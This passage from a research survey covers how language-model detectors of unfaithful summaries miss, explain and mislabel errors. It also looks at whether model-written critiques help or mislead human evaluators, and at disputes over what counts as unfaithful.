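| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | **110** |

The figures in bold show how the models rated their own responses. None of the three ranked itself first. Gemini rated itself slightly below o3-mini, although the other two judges rated Gemini higher. All three judges ranked Llama last, but Llama did so by a smaller margin. It flagged 16 more of its own responses than of o3-mini's, while the other two judges flagged 41 and 43 more.

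Llama may have been less likely to flag its own mistakes, or it may have wrongly flagged more of o3-mini's responses, which would also shrink the margin. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so the counts don't show which happened. They show only how often each model flagged its own responses, and a model could flag 64 of them while missing most of the unfaithful ones.

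## Which kinds of error go undetected

GPT-5 missed 87 of the 300 unfaithful sentences in VeriGray. If a detector's misses fall mostly on a few kinds of error rather than evenly across all of them, it will probably miss those kinds again on a second reading. Several studies have sorted errors by kind and scored detectors on each.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, illustrated their categories with a short text about vaccines. In slightly different words, it comes to this:

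> In 2019 the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To make it, scientists sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then ran successful trials. Trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, but scientists say one is unlikely to be ready this year.

The examples below of a swapped date, an invented fact and a wrong link are adapted from theirs.

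| Kind of error | Unfaithful sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number, date or pronoun | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. | 2014 was the year of the outbreak. |
| Antonym | A COVID-19 vaccine is likely to be ready this year. | Scientists call this unlikely. |
| Negation | Trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have not begun. | They have begun. |
| Invented fact | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | The text does not mention China. |
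| Wrong link between true facts | Scientists ran successful trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA. | The sequencing came first. |
| Plausible inference stated as fact | The 2014 outbreak prompted scientists to develop the Ebola vaccine. | The text gives dates but no motive. |
| Lost hedging | No COVID-19 vaccine will be ready this year. | Scientists say only that it is unlikely. |

The kinds of error overlap. The sentence about the outbreak, for example, also contains a causal link that is not in the text. Even when all three of Pagnoni and colleagues' annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, they agreed only modestly on the kind of error (kappa = 0.39). Scores for a single kind of error are therefore less reliable than overall scores.

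### Planted errors in 2023

Laban and colleagues sorted the unfaithful summaries in SummEdits, their benchmark of edited summaries, by type of edit. The table gives balanced accuracy in 2023, both averaged over ten language models and three specialised detectors and for GPT-4 alone.

| Kind of edit | Share of unfaithful summaries | Average | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entity or phrase | 78% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
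| Antonym | 48% | 62.9% | 81.3% |
| Invented fact | 22% | 64.1% | 87.0% |
| Negation | 18% | 69.7% | 92.7% |

If every row in the table uses the same faithful summaries, and so has the same false-alarm rate, the differences in recall are twice as large as the differences in the table. GPT-4's recall would then be 21 points higher on negations than on changed entities. A score of 92.7% requires a false-alarm rate below 15%, so GPT-4 must have missed at least a fifth of the summaries with a changed entity.

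The shares add up to 166% because many summaries contained more than one kind of edit. Negations may look easy to detect partly because other edits came with them. The labels are also imperfect because GPT-4 assigned them. One of the researchers had first labelled 200 summaries by hand to test GPT-4.

The number of kinds mattered at least as much as which kinds they were.

| Kinds of edit in the summary | Average | GPT-4 |
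|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 94.3% |

Each additional kind of edit in a summary seems simply to give the average detector another chance to notice an error. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 20% and a 23% chance of noticing each kind of edit, independently of the others. Its balanced accuracy would rise from 59% with one kind to 76% with four, close to what Laban and colleagues found. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4 would gain roughly ten points from a second kind, but it gained only two. GPT-4's misses probably cluster in certain summaries or documents, where a second error is also hard to see.

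In 2023, Laban and colleagues also reported recall for each kind of error on their 150 items from FactCC, the set whose errors were made by simple rules.

| Error | Average of 17 language models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun swap | 38.9% | 74.1% |
| Entity swap | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| Date swap | 45.0% | 74.9% |
| Number swap | 48.8% | 84.3% |
| Negated sentence | 56.1% | 81.6% |

Pronoun swaps were the hardest errors to detect on average, but the average includes models that accepted nearly every summary as faithful. Dolly, a small open model, caught only 6% of the pronoun swaps and 11% of the entity swaps. GPT-4 missed date errors about as often as pronoun swaps, and with only 25 items of each kind, a difference of ten points could easily be chance. The specialised detector SummaC provides some further evidence that pronouns are difficult, since it caught 80% of the pronoun swaps and every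 error of the other four kinds. To recognise that "he" is wrong, a detector has to work out whom the word refers to, and it may also treat the error as bad grammar rather than a factual mistake.

### Errors that every model missed

In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) tested more than 20 language models on 2,121 summaries, each with one small, precise edit meant to make it unfaithful. Every model judged the same 60 summaries faithful. If the models had missed errors independently at the reported rates, we would expect fewer than one summary to get past all of them. Detectors evidently share weaknesses here, as they did on FaithBench, so adding a second detector helps less than its own score suggests.

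Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. In a pilot, about 7% of the edits that changed only a small part of the summary turned out to be harmless. But Thorat and colleagues read the 60 summaries themselves and sorted most of the errors into three groups:

- information that the document does not contain
- wrong inferences from information that it does contain
- slight shifts in meaning.

These groups contain no swapped dates, numbers or antonyms because Thorat and colleagues had already used GPT-4 Turbo to remove such edits as trivial. Their absence is therefore not evidence that models always catch them. Treating antonyms as trivial was questionable, since GPT-4's lowest score on SummEdits was for antonyms.

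### Mistakes in summaries of conversations

Conversations leave a lot unsaid, and a summarizer may fill the gaps. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) hired two fact-checkers to mark unsupported words in summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Roughly 38% of the two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, the paper's term for conclusions that a conversation suggests but does not state.

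In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". He probably is, though neither of them says so. In another, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as his daughter, which is a much weaker inference. Ferracane and colleagues consider such inferences reasonable in casual conversation but more serious in other settings, such as when a summary of a medical appointment infers from a discussion of blood sugar that the patient has diabetes.

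Circumstantial inferences made up only 1% of the errors of BART, an older summarizer. When BART referred to the wrong person, it had nearly always used a pronoun or noun with the wrong referent. In the newer models' summaries, more than half of such errors attributed a statement or a piece of information to the wrong source.

Detection became harder as the errors changed. When asked directly whether a summary was consistent, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on summaries by older systems and 60.3% on those by GPT-4 and Alpaca. According to Ferracane and colleagues, AggreFact had similarly found in 2022 that different generations of summarizers made different kinds of error, and that detectors' performance varied accordingly.

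These errors were hard to detect partly because the general prompt did not describe them. ChatGPT scored 64.8% on the newer models' summaries when one general prompt asked it to list unsupported phrases, and 70.3% when each kind of error had its own prompt describing it. Circumstantial inferences were among the errors it found more often with the separate prompts.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent detectors. Llama 3.3 70B summarized 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators recorded which kinds of error each summary contained. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for one kind of error at a time, using a definition and examples. The table gives their balanced accuracy. Most of the examples come from a conversation about a recipe.

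| Kind of error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | A mushroom recipe becomes a tofu recipe | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Invented statement | The request gains "a side of greens" | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Wrongly linked items | Roasted beets and potato salad become roasted potato and beet salad | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Wrong speaker | The assistant, not the person, calls the recipe yummy | 70.8% | 72.9% |
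| Added explanation | The person asked "probably because they were hungry" | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Claim reported as fact | The assistant looked up a recipe, when it had only said so | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong order | A remark becomes the answer to a question that came after it | 78.4% | 73.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude both performed close to chance at detecting changed meanings, which include exaggerations, questions turned into statements, misread idioms and simple swaps. The results don't list lost hedging separately. The closest category is claims reported as fact, where the summary drops "the assistant said", and GPT-5 was much better than Claude at detecting these.

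The added explanations resemble circumstantial inferences, and both models did fairly well on them. Current models can apparently recognise such additions when prompted to look for them, but this does not show how many they would flag in an ordinary faithfulness check.

Most kinds of error occurred in 15% to 30% of the summaries, so each score is based on about 30 to 60 examples and could be off by about nine points either way. A judge also had to classify an error as the annotators did. If it classified the tofu as an invented statement, it could lose credit both for missing a change of meaning and for wrongly reporting an invention. Models have struggled with this kind of classification before. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for only one kind of error in FactCC, it found at least 88% of that kind, but flagged so many others that most of its flags were wrong.

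Even when Ramnath and colleagues asked the models only whether a summary contained a hallucination, and not which kind, GPT-5 scored at most 67% and Claude at most 68%. The researchers suspect that the models accept changes of meaning that the annotators, who followed a fairly strict standard, did not, so some of the apparent misses may be disputed cases.

### Why some errors are easy to miss

An unfaithful claim may look supported because it uses the source's words and stays on topic. In the vaccine text, "China" stands out as new, while "2014" appears next to the Ebola vaccine. GPT-4's scores on SummEdits fit this idea, since the model was better at detecting invented facts than changed entities.

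Shared wording cannot be the whole explanation for why errors go undetected. A negated sentence such as "Trials have not begun" keeps nearly all the source's words, but negations were the easiest errors for the average model in both 2023 tests. Antonyms were hard, even though they often introduce a word that the document lacks. A negation openly reverses a claim, so a detector that finds the matching sentence can identify the conflict at once. When a change is slight, the claim is still nearly right, and the detector must also determine whether the difference matters. This would explain why slight shifts in meaning were among the errors that every model missed in SummExecEdit.

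Errors may also be harder to detect when the evidence against them is spread across the document. One sentence is enough to disprove a wrong date, but disproving a wrong cause or order may require two passages that are pages apart. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) compared three older automatic measures of consistency on FRANK. They generally did worst on errors in pronouns and in the links between statements, which gives this idea some support. But GPT-5's highest score in the DIAL-SUMMER table was for events in the wrong order. Those conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, so the relevant passages were never far apart. None of these studies tested the effect of distance directly by keeping an error the same while moving the evidence further apart.

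Some additions probably go undetected because they match the detector's memory. As VeriGray showed, models usually accept sentences that need outside knowledge to support them. Memory can also override the source when a model writes. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote text from lists of facts, some of them deliberately false. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, despite instructions to keep every value exactly. A detector with the same memory might accept 1620 in a summary, but the experiment did not test detection.

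### The errors models write and the errors they miss

An error does the most damage when models both write it often and miss it often. Planted errors are a poor guide to which errors models often write. Changed entities far outnumber invented facts in SummEdits, but in models' own summaries additions are far more common than distortions. VeriGray has four times as many fabricated sentences as contradicting ones. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of faithfulness errors in summaries of whole books added unsupported material and 5% distorted the source. The distortions were split almost evenly between wrong relations and wrong entities.

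Older systems made a different mix of errors. In FRANK's summaries of longer news stories, the most frequent errors were wrong entities and wrong pronouns or other references. Better pretrained systems made fewer mistakes within single statements but still had trouble linking statements.

Sentences labeled "fabricated" sometimes only connect facts from the document wrongly. Ding and colleagues gave that label to the sentence about the golfer who tied a record with his two holes-in-one, although all it does is misconnect facts from the document. Counts of fabrications therefore overstate how often models bring in new material. The four FaithBench annotators who read the sentence had also found it difficult, with one calling it benign and two questionable.

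The errors that models write only partly overlap with the errors they miss. Inventions are common, but the SummEdits scores suggest that capable detectors find them more easily than small changes. True additions are also common. If GPT-5 passed even half of the roughly 180 sentences in VeriGray that need outside knowledge as faithful, those would outnumber the 87 errors it missed in the main test. True additions could therefore be the largest group of undetected errors under a strict definition of faithfulness, though many readers would not mind them. Changed meanings are a clearer problem because they misrepresent the source and recent models barely detect them.

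Knowing where errors tend to occur in a summary may help a person decide where to look. In DIAL-SUMMER, additions occurred mostly at the end, where the summarizer often made a comment of its own. Summaries tended to report a person's claims as fact at the start, often because the person had opened the conversation by explaining why they were asking. Changes in meaning occurred mostly in the middle, so a reader who checked only the start and end would miss many of the errors that detectors also miss.

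All of these comparisons depend on errors that annotators noticed. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful in four test sets. All five language models used as judges flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the set, and a manual review confirmed that some of the flagged sentences contained real errors. Annotators and models can also miss the same error, and then the sentence counts as faithful and the error appears in none of the figures.

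## Explaining the error, and helping human evaluators find it

If a detector identifies the error in a summary instead of only flagging the summary, the reader has to check just one claim rather than search the whole document for the problem. This saves work only if the detector identifies the right error and people notice when it hasn't.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In 2023, Laban and colleagues collected more than 3,600 explanations from 16 language models. Each explanation was about a summary that the model had correctly flagged as inconsistent. The summaries came from FactCC, the set whose errors were made by simple rules. Annotators who didn't know which model had written an explanation gave it one of five labels: entirely correct, partially correct, missing, unrelated or incorrect. They labelled about 200 explanations more than once, and their agreement was fairly good (kappa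 = 0.72).

Nine of the 16 models gave a correct explanation less than 10% of the time. Only GPT-4, Claude V1.3 and Bard did so more than half the time, even though the errors were as simple as a swapped date or pronoun.

Better detectors did not always give better explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's balanced accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher than Claude V1.3's, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only about half as many correct explanations. Some of its verdicts may have been correct by chance, or it may have detected something odd about the summary without identifying the error.

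The models also failed in different ways. Davinci-001 and Davinci-002 often gave a verdict without the reason the prompt asked for. LLaMA-13B and Command-XL tended to write something irrelevant, such as a new summary or a fact missing from the one they were checking. MPT-7B-Chat and Dolly gave plausible but false reasons. MPT-7B-Chat was correct about as often as Davinci-003 (21% and 24%), but Davinci-003 was much more likely to give no reason when it failed. Laban and colleagues consider giving no reason better than giving a false one, which can mislead the reader.

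These models are now old, but newer ones also found it difficult to explain errors, as their low joint scores on SummExecEdit showed.

### Listing every error

A summary can contain several errors, and someone correcting it needs to know about all of them. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked models to list every error. In one of their examples, a text about Apollo 11 gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, and puts the launch on July 16, 1969 and the landing four days later. The summary makes both men 39 and has them land on July 16. A model that reports only the wrong age has found one of the two errors.

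The test set contains about 1,400 summaries, roughly four-fifths of them inconsistent. GPT-4o compared each model's list with the annotators' list, and people who checked its matching found it reliable. The table gives results for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Errors it named (recall) | Share of its complaints that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 66% |
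| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 68% |

Even the best of these models missed a third of the errors, and a third of its error reports were wrong. All four models date from 2024, so current models may do better.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tested the models on only the summaries that contained errors, with and without telling them so. The hint hardly helped them find more errors, raising average recall only from 57% to 58%, while average precision fell from about 72% to 67%. A model can therefore be told that a summary contains an error and still fail to locate it. This fits the explanation of the CD gap in which a judge detects an error without identifying which claim is wrong.

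However, counting a summary as inconsistent if the model listed at least one error gave a better balance of precision and recall than asking the model for a verdict directly. Models asked directly were more cautious and missed more of the flawed summaries. Saunders and colleagues had expected in 2022 that writing critiques might help a model judge, as it did here.

The models most often failed to list true additions, which are correct facts that the article does not contain. For example, one summary correctly said that a Japanese spacecraft landed on the asteroid Ryugu, but the article did not name the asteroid. To test whether the models' own knowledge caused these misses, annotators replaced unnoticed true additions with false ones of the same kind, such as one British city for another. The models detected 88% of the altered errors. This is good evidence that a detector accepts some unsupported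 claims because they match its existing knowledge.

Many of the false complaints were about omissions, even though the models had been instructed to check only what the summary said. Others arose because the models failed to recognize that a claim followed from the text. A reader who wants to know only whether a summary is faithful would have to discard both kinds.

### Training a detector to explain itself

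Most specialised detectors return only a verdict. FaithLens, the small detector that matched GPT-5.2 on accuracy, also writes an explanation. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes HuDEx, which justifies its verdicts in words, and FENCE, which identifies errors claim by claim.

Si and colleagues began by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write verdicts and explanations for a large set of training examples. They discarded the examples with wrong verdicts. They also discarded explanations that did not make the model they were about to train more confident in the right verdict. A further filter kept the examples varied. After learning from the remaining examples, FaithLens went through reinforcement learning, in which each response could earn three points:

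- one for a correct verdict
- one if the explanation led a weaker model to the correct verdict
- one for using the right format.

Awarding a point for explanations is a clever way to avoid having people grade them, but it rewards a convincing explanation more directly than a true one. Suppose FaithLens flags the summary that calls Mary Berry "he", but gives the false reason that she never cited loyalty to the BBC. If the weaker model relies on this reason, it will correctly call the summary unfaithful, and the explanation will earn the point. The weaker model also sees the document, so it might reject the explanation, but the scoring doesn't require it to.

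GPT-4.1 then graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4, compared with 71.9 for the Llama model it was built from, 84.1 for GPT-4o and 94.4 for GPT-5.2. On 120 examples, people found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but they more often preferred GPT-4o's for readability. Without the point for explanations, FaithLens's average grade fell by about six, but its detection score fell by less than one.

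These grades cannot be compared with the 2023 results. GPT-4.1 graded only explanations that came with a correct verdict, and none of its three criteria specifically covers whether the explanation names the real error, which even a clear and detailed explanation can fail to do.

### Showing critiques to people

A flawed critique can still be useful if a person can recognise its mistakes. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 by asking labellers to find as many flaws as they could in topic-based summaries. They used texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than those in most of the study, so that help would make more difference.

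Each question had three summaries. The best model wrote one, and a labeller wrote the other two, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The misleading summary had to contain a serious flaw that would take a reader a long time to find, such as contradicting an obscure passage or omitting an important detail. Other labellers, who had not seen the text, then looked for flaws with or without help.

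Evaluators with help saw eight critiques by the best model, with duplicates removed, ranked from most to least helpful by the model's own score. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

Labellers with help found about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. For the model's own summaries, help raised the share with a reported flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Help made little difference to how long labellers took. In an earlier trial, they found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

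Labellers might have reported more flaws simply because they accepted bad critiques. The misleading summaries provide a check on this, because the people who wrote them knew which flaw they had planted. These writers also judged whether each critique was valid. The counts of all critiques and of invalid ones are calculated from the reported averages.

| Per 100 misleading summaries | Without help | With eight critiques |
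|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27 | 45 |
| All critiques | 85 | 135 |
| Valid critiques | 62 | 96 |
| Invalid critiques | 23 | 39 |

With help, labellers wrote more critiques, but the share that were valid barely changed (71%, compared with 73% without help), so they also wrote more invalid ones. For every 100 summaries, they found about 18 more planted flaws and wrote 16 more invalid critiques. That is worthwhile if someone checks the critiques before acting on them, but less so if each critique automatically lowers a summary's score.

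Labellers who were given critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. If having critiques did not change how well labellers searched on their own, the critiques revealed about a quarter of the flaws labellers would otherwise have missed.

This check covered only the misleading summaries, all of which contained a serious flaw. The model had to criticise every summary, and any critique of a perfect summary would be false. Its critiques could therefore be valid less often on good summaries, and some of the rise from 54% to 78% may come from false or trivial complaints.

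Help also improved checks for faithfulness less than these totals suggest. Labellers with help found more inaccuracies, and more major and critical flaws, but the largest increases were in omissions and minor flaws.

### Where critiques did not help

Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined choice of five people working without critiques as the right answer and tested whether critiques brought one person's choices closer to it. Critiques written by people gave a statistically significant improvement. Critiques written by the model made people faster, but the small gain in accuracy could have been noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect would have taken much more labelling.

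A critique can reveal a flaw without helping anyone choose between the summaries, for example if the model finds a similar omission in each one. The test may also have underrated the critiques. If all five people had overlooked a serious error and a critique revealed it, a person who chose correctly because of it would have been marked wrong.

The researchers also considered leaving out human evaluators and treating a summary as good if the model's best critique of it seemed unhelpful. This is a simple form of debate, in which one model output argues against another. But it would rely on the helpfulness scores, which never matched the direct flaw score at telling honest summaries from misleading ones. Saunders and colleagues concluded that, for this task, training on helpfulness scores might work less well than training on people's direct judgements.

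A better score could change this. The researchers expected better results from a model trained to predict how severe a flaw is, not just whether a critique is helpful.

### Revising a summary from its critiques

A model can also use a critique to rewrite its own summary. Saunders and colleagues compared this with asking for an improved summary without a critique. After each rewrite, the model's flaw score determined whether the new version replaced the original.

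Both methods clearly improved on the original summaries for the larger models but made little or no difference for the smaller ones. When small models had to keep a rewrite based on a critique, the results were very poor. Critiques seemed to produce better rewrites than the plain request only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful.

That selection takes extra computation. Using extra computation to write eight new summaries and keep the best worked about as well. Rewriting one summary eight times without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better than using critiques. These results are noisy, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from having several attempts to choose from.

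### When people trust the explanation too much

Some people may not check a summary at all. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people how far they trusted the summaries and reports of a system for reviewing scientific literature without further human checking. After briefly using the system, 22 of them, about a third, gave high ratings. They may not act on the trust they reported, but that is a large share for a task in which errors matter.

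Even people who do check can rely too heavily on a machine's advice, which is called automation bias. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: following bad advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. With critiques, these would mean accepting a false complaint, or no longer looking for flaws that the critique doesn't list.

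The 2022 experiment gives weak evidence of the second kind. Assisted labellers found about 50% more critiques than unassisted labellers did, but the number they adopted from the model was about equal to the unassisted labellers' total. They must therefore have written only about half as many of their own. They may have had no need to write down flaws the model had already named, but they may also have searched less.

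Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested over-trust more directly. They gave 162 members of the public a table of facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles on threatened species. Some entries were short, such as the location of a study, and others were lists or summaries, such as its main finding. The researchers had put errors in 30% of the entries. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an explanation by a language model.

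The last three columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries each group judged were wrong.

| What people saw | Seconds per entry | Accuracy | Wrong entries caught | Correct entries rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 81% | 16% | 82% |
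| Model's explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant. But people who saw an explanation accepted 86.5% of the entries, although only 70% were correct. They caught far fewer of the wrong ones, yet were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups. The explanations also made them trust the original AI system more. The explanations mainly harmed judgements of the lists and summaries, while accuracy on short entries was similar in all three groups.

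The experiment was a severe test, because Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each entry. The model sometimes explained that an entry was wrong, but mostly argued for whatever it was given. Participants could not see the article, and were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. They were also not professionals with a stake in the result.

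OpenAI's critic had the opposite instruction, to find fault with every summary. People will reject good summaries if they trust such a critic too much, and accept bad ones if they put too much trust in a model that defends every summary. An assistant that argues both for and against a claim might reduce both problems. Irons and colleagues report promising results for this approach in fact-checking, though some over-reliance remained.

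Some explanations are also easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A critique such as "the article gives Armstrong's age as 38" is easy to check, because the reader can search for his name. A critique such as "the article never mentions Ryugu" takes more work, and a claim that the whole summary is faithful takes the most, because the reader has to compare every statement with the document. Critiques are therefore probably safest for contradictions, although additions are the more common error in models' summaries.

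Pointing to the evidence may be enough to save time. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the retrieved paragraphs made people faster without making them miss errors. Saunders and colleagues found that adding quotations to critiques saved labellers just under a minute per summary but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest strings of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time and did not require a model to choose the quotations.

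According to *Trusting the Tool*, having people decide before they see the machine's advice can also reduce over-reliance. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did something similar when they built their test set. They started from errors people had already described, then had a model suggest as many further errors as possible, and reviewed each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries the earlier annotators had labelled consistent, 128 contained an error.

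These reviewers were researchers who knew that many of the model's suggestions would be false, so they had good reason to be sceptical. Nobody made a second pass without the model, and such a pass might also have found some of the missing errors. Even so, the result suggests that a model can provide a useful second check after people have done the work once, although here experts had to review every suggestion.

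## Disagreement over what counts as unfaithful

Researchers score detectors against human labels, so a detector can lose points when a label is wrong or disputed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found wrong labels when they checked summaries that earlier annotators had called consistent. A label is disputed when two careful annotators could label the same sentence differently without either having missed anything.

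### Outside knowledge and double readings

Many disputes are over summaries that rely on outside knowledge. One example is the VeriGray summary that turned the golfer Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets into six wins in the Masters Tournament. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so a golf fan will see a paraphrase, but someone who doesn't follow golf can't infer the wins from the jackets. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case in which a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, but an annotator might not know that.

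Other disputes arise because a sentence has two readings. Another article in VeriGray says that, according to Turkey, a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". The summary says the airspace was Syrian. If "its" means Turkey's, the summary contradicts the article. Ding and colleagues thought "its" could also be read in a way that supports the summary, so they labelled the sentence ambiguous. The first reading seems much more natural, because countries usually warn aircraft out of their own airspace, but that argument relies on outside knowledge.

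The FaithBench annotators had all called the airspace sentence a clear error. They had also all accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, though Ding and colleagues thought a reader could work out that year only by knowing when the prize's 46th year fell. Annotators on one team can therefore all agree on a case that another team would label differently.

### The strict and the permissive view

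On the strict view, only the document counts. On the permissive view, common knowledge counts too. If $D$ is the document, $K$ is common knowledge and $\vDash$ means "implies", a summary is faithful when every claim $c$ in it satisfies

$$\text{strict: } D \vDash c \qquad\qquad \text{permissive: } D \cup K \vDash c$$

The sentence about the Masters fails the strict test. It passes the permissive one if $K$ includes the custom of the green jacket.

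The best reason for the strict view is that annotators all have the same document, but they don't all have the same common knowledge. AIS, a widely used annotation scheme, relies on what a "generic hearer" would accept, and Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise. Letting $K$ include every true fact would remove the vagueness, but it would also turn a test of faithfulness largely into a test of truth.

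The best reason for the permissive view is that nobody can understand a text without some outside knowledge. Taken literally, the strict view would reject a summary for saying "water" where the document says "H₂O", though no reader would object to that. Ding and colleagues avoid this by counting knowledge of the language as part of the document. But the line between knowledge of the language and knowledge of the world is not sharp. A British reader knows "Tory" and "Conservative" as synonyms, while someone else might have to learn the connection as a fact about politics. The strict view therefore needs a boundary too, but it counts every VeriGray sentence that depends on outside knowledge as unfaithful, which leaves only the few sentences with two readings in dispute.

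A capable detector can score poorly if it applies a different standard from the one behind the labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers by small models to general questions, each with a short reference answer. A human annotator labelled an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or made a false claim. Models then judged the same answers under two prompts. One told them to flag anything the reference did not support, and the other gave them the annotator's standard. The table adds up the results for the three models that wrote the answers, and balanced accuracy is calculated from these totals.

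| Judge | Standard in the prompt | Good answers flagged (of 499) | Bad answers missed (of 401) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 381 | 4 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same as the annotator's | 76 | 47 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 84 | 43 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same as the annotator's | 54 | 58 | 87% |

GPT-5.4 scored 25 points below Claude with the strict prompt, but the two were level with the other prompt. GPT-5.4 had followed the strict instruction closely, while Claude accepted most additions that were true but not in the source, whichever prompt it was given. If the human labels had been strict, GPT-5.4 might well have scored higher than Claude.

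The effect should be smaller for summaries, because an article supports most of what its summary contains, while a reference answer of a few words supports almost no extra detail. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the source is often the right target for summaries, but they object to tests that use strict labels when they are meant to measure truth.

### Labels in AggreFact and DialSummEval

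GPT-4 flagged 101 AggreFact summaries that were labeled faithful. Its explanation was at least partly right for 80 of them, so about four-fifths of the false alarms counted against it were real errors in the summaries. Laban and colleagues conclude that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels are wrong. The true figure could be higher, because they did not look for errors that GPT-4 also missed or for faithful summaries labeled unfaithful.

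The specialised detector DAE scored 76.0% on AggreFact and GPT-4 scored 73.6%. Correcting the labels could reverse that order, unless many of DAE's apparent false alarms were also real errors.

Three annotators rated the consistency of each summary in DialSummEval, a test set of dialogue summaries, from 1 to 5, with only moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67). Laban and colleagues grouped the summaries by average rating, which separated borderline cases from clear ones, and recorded how many in each group each detector passed as consistent.

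| Detector | Rated 1.5 | Rated 2.5 | Rated 3 | Rated 3.5 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 25% | 56% | 79% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 30% | 46% | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 7% | 25% | 46% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude 1.3 | 1% | 11% | 13% | 34% | 37% | 46% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly all the lowest-rated summaries and passed most of the highest-rated ones, but it passed only about half of those rated 3.5 or 4. The detectors also differed most on summaries with middling ratings. PaLM 2 passed 79% of the summaries rated 3, and Claude passed 13%. Turning the ratings into yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off, so summaries just above and below it get opposite labels despite nearly equal ratings. GPT-4 had the best balanced accuracy on these labels, at 68.4%.

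Laban and colleagues blame the rating scale for the disagreement, since it is hard to say what separates a 3 from a 4. They recommend asking annotators whether the summary contains any inconsistency. Yes-or-no answers are easier to interpret, but annotators still have to decide the borderline cases, so SummEdits leaves those cases out.

### What relabelling changes

Seo and colleagues measured how much a ranking of detectors changes when labels are wrong or disputed. They took 1,749 statements, each paired with a document, from 14 test sets, several of which contain summaries. Rereading them all would have been slow, so they used models to find suspicious labels.

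1. Four language models judged every statement and gave their reasons. The researchers kept the 40% of statements on which at least one model disagreed with the label.
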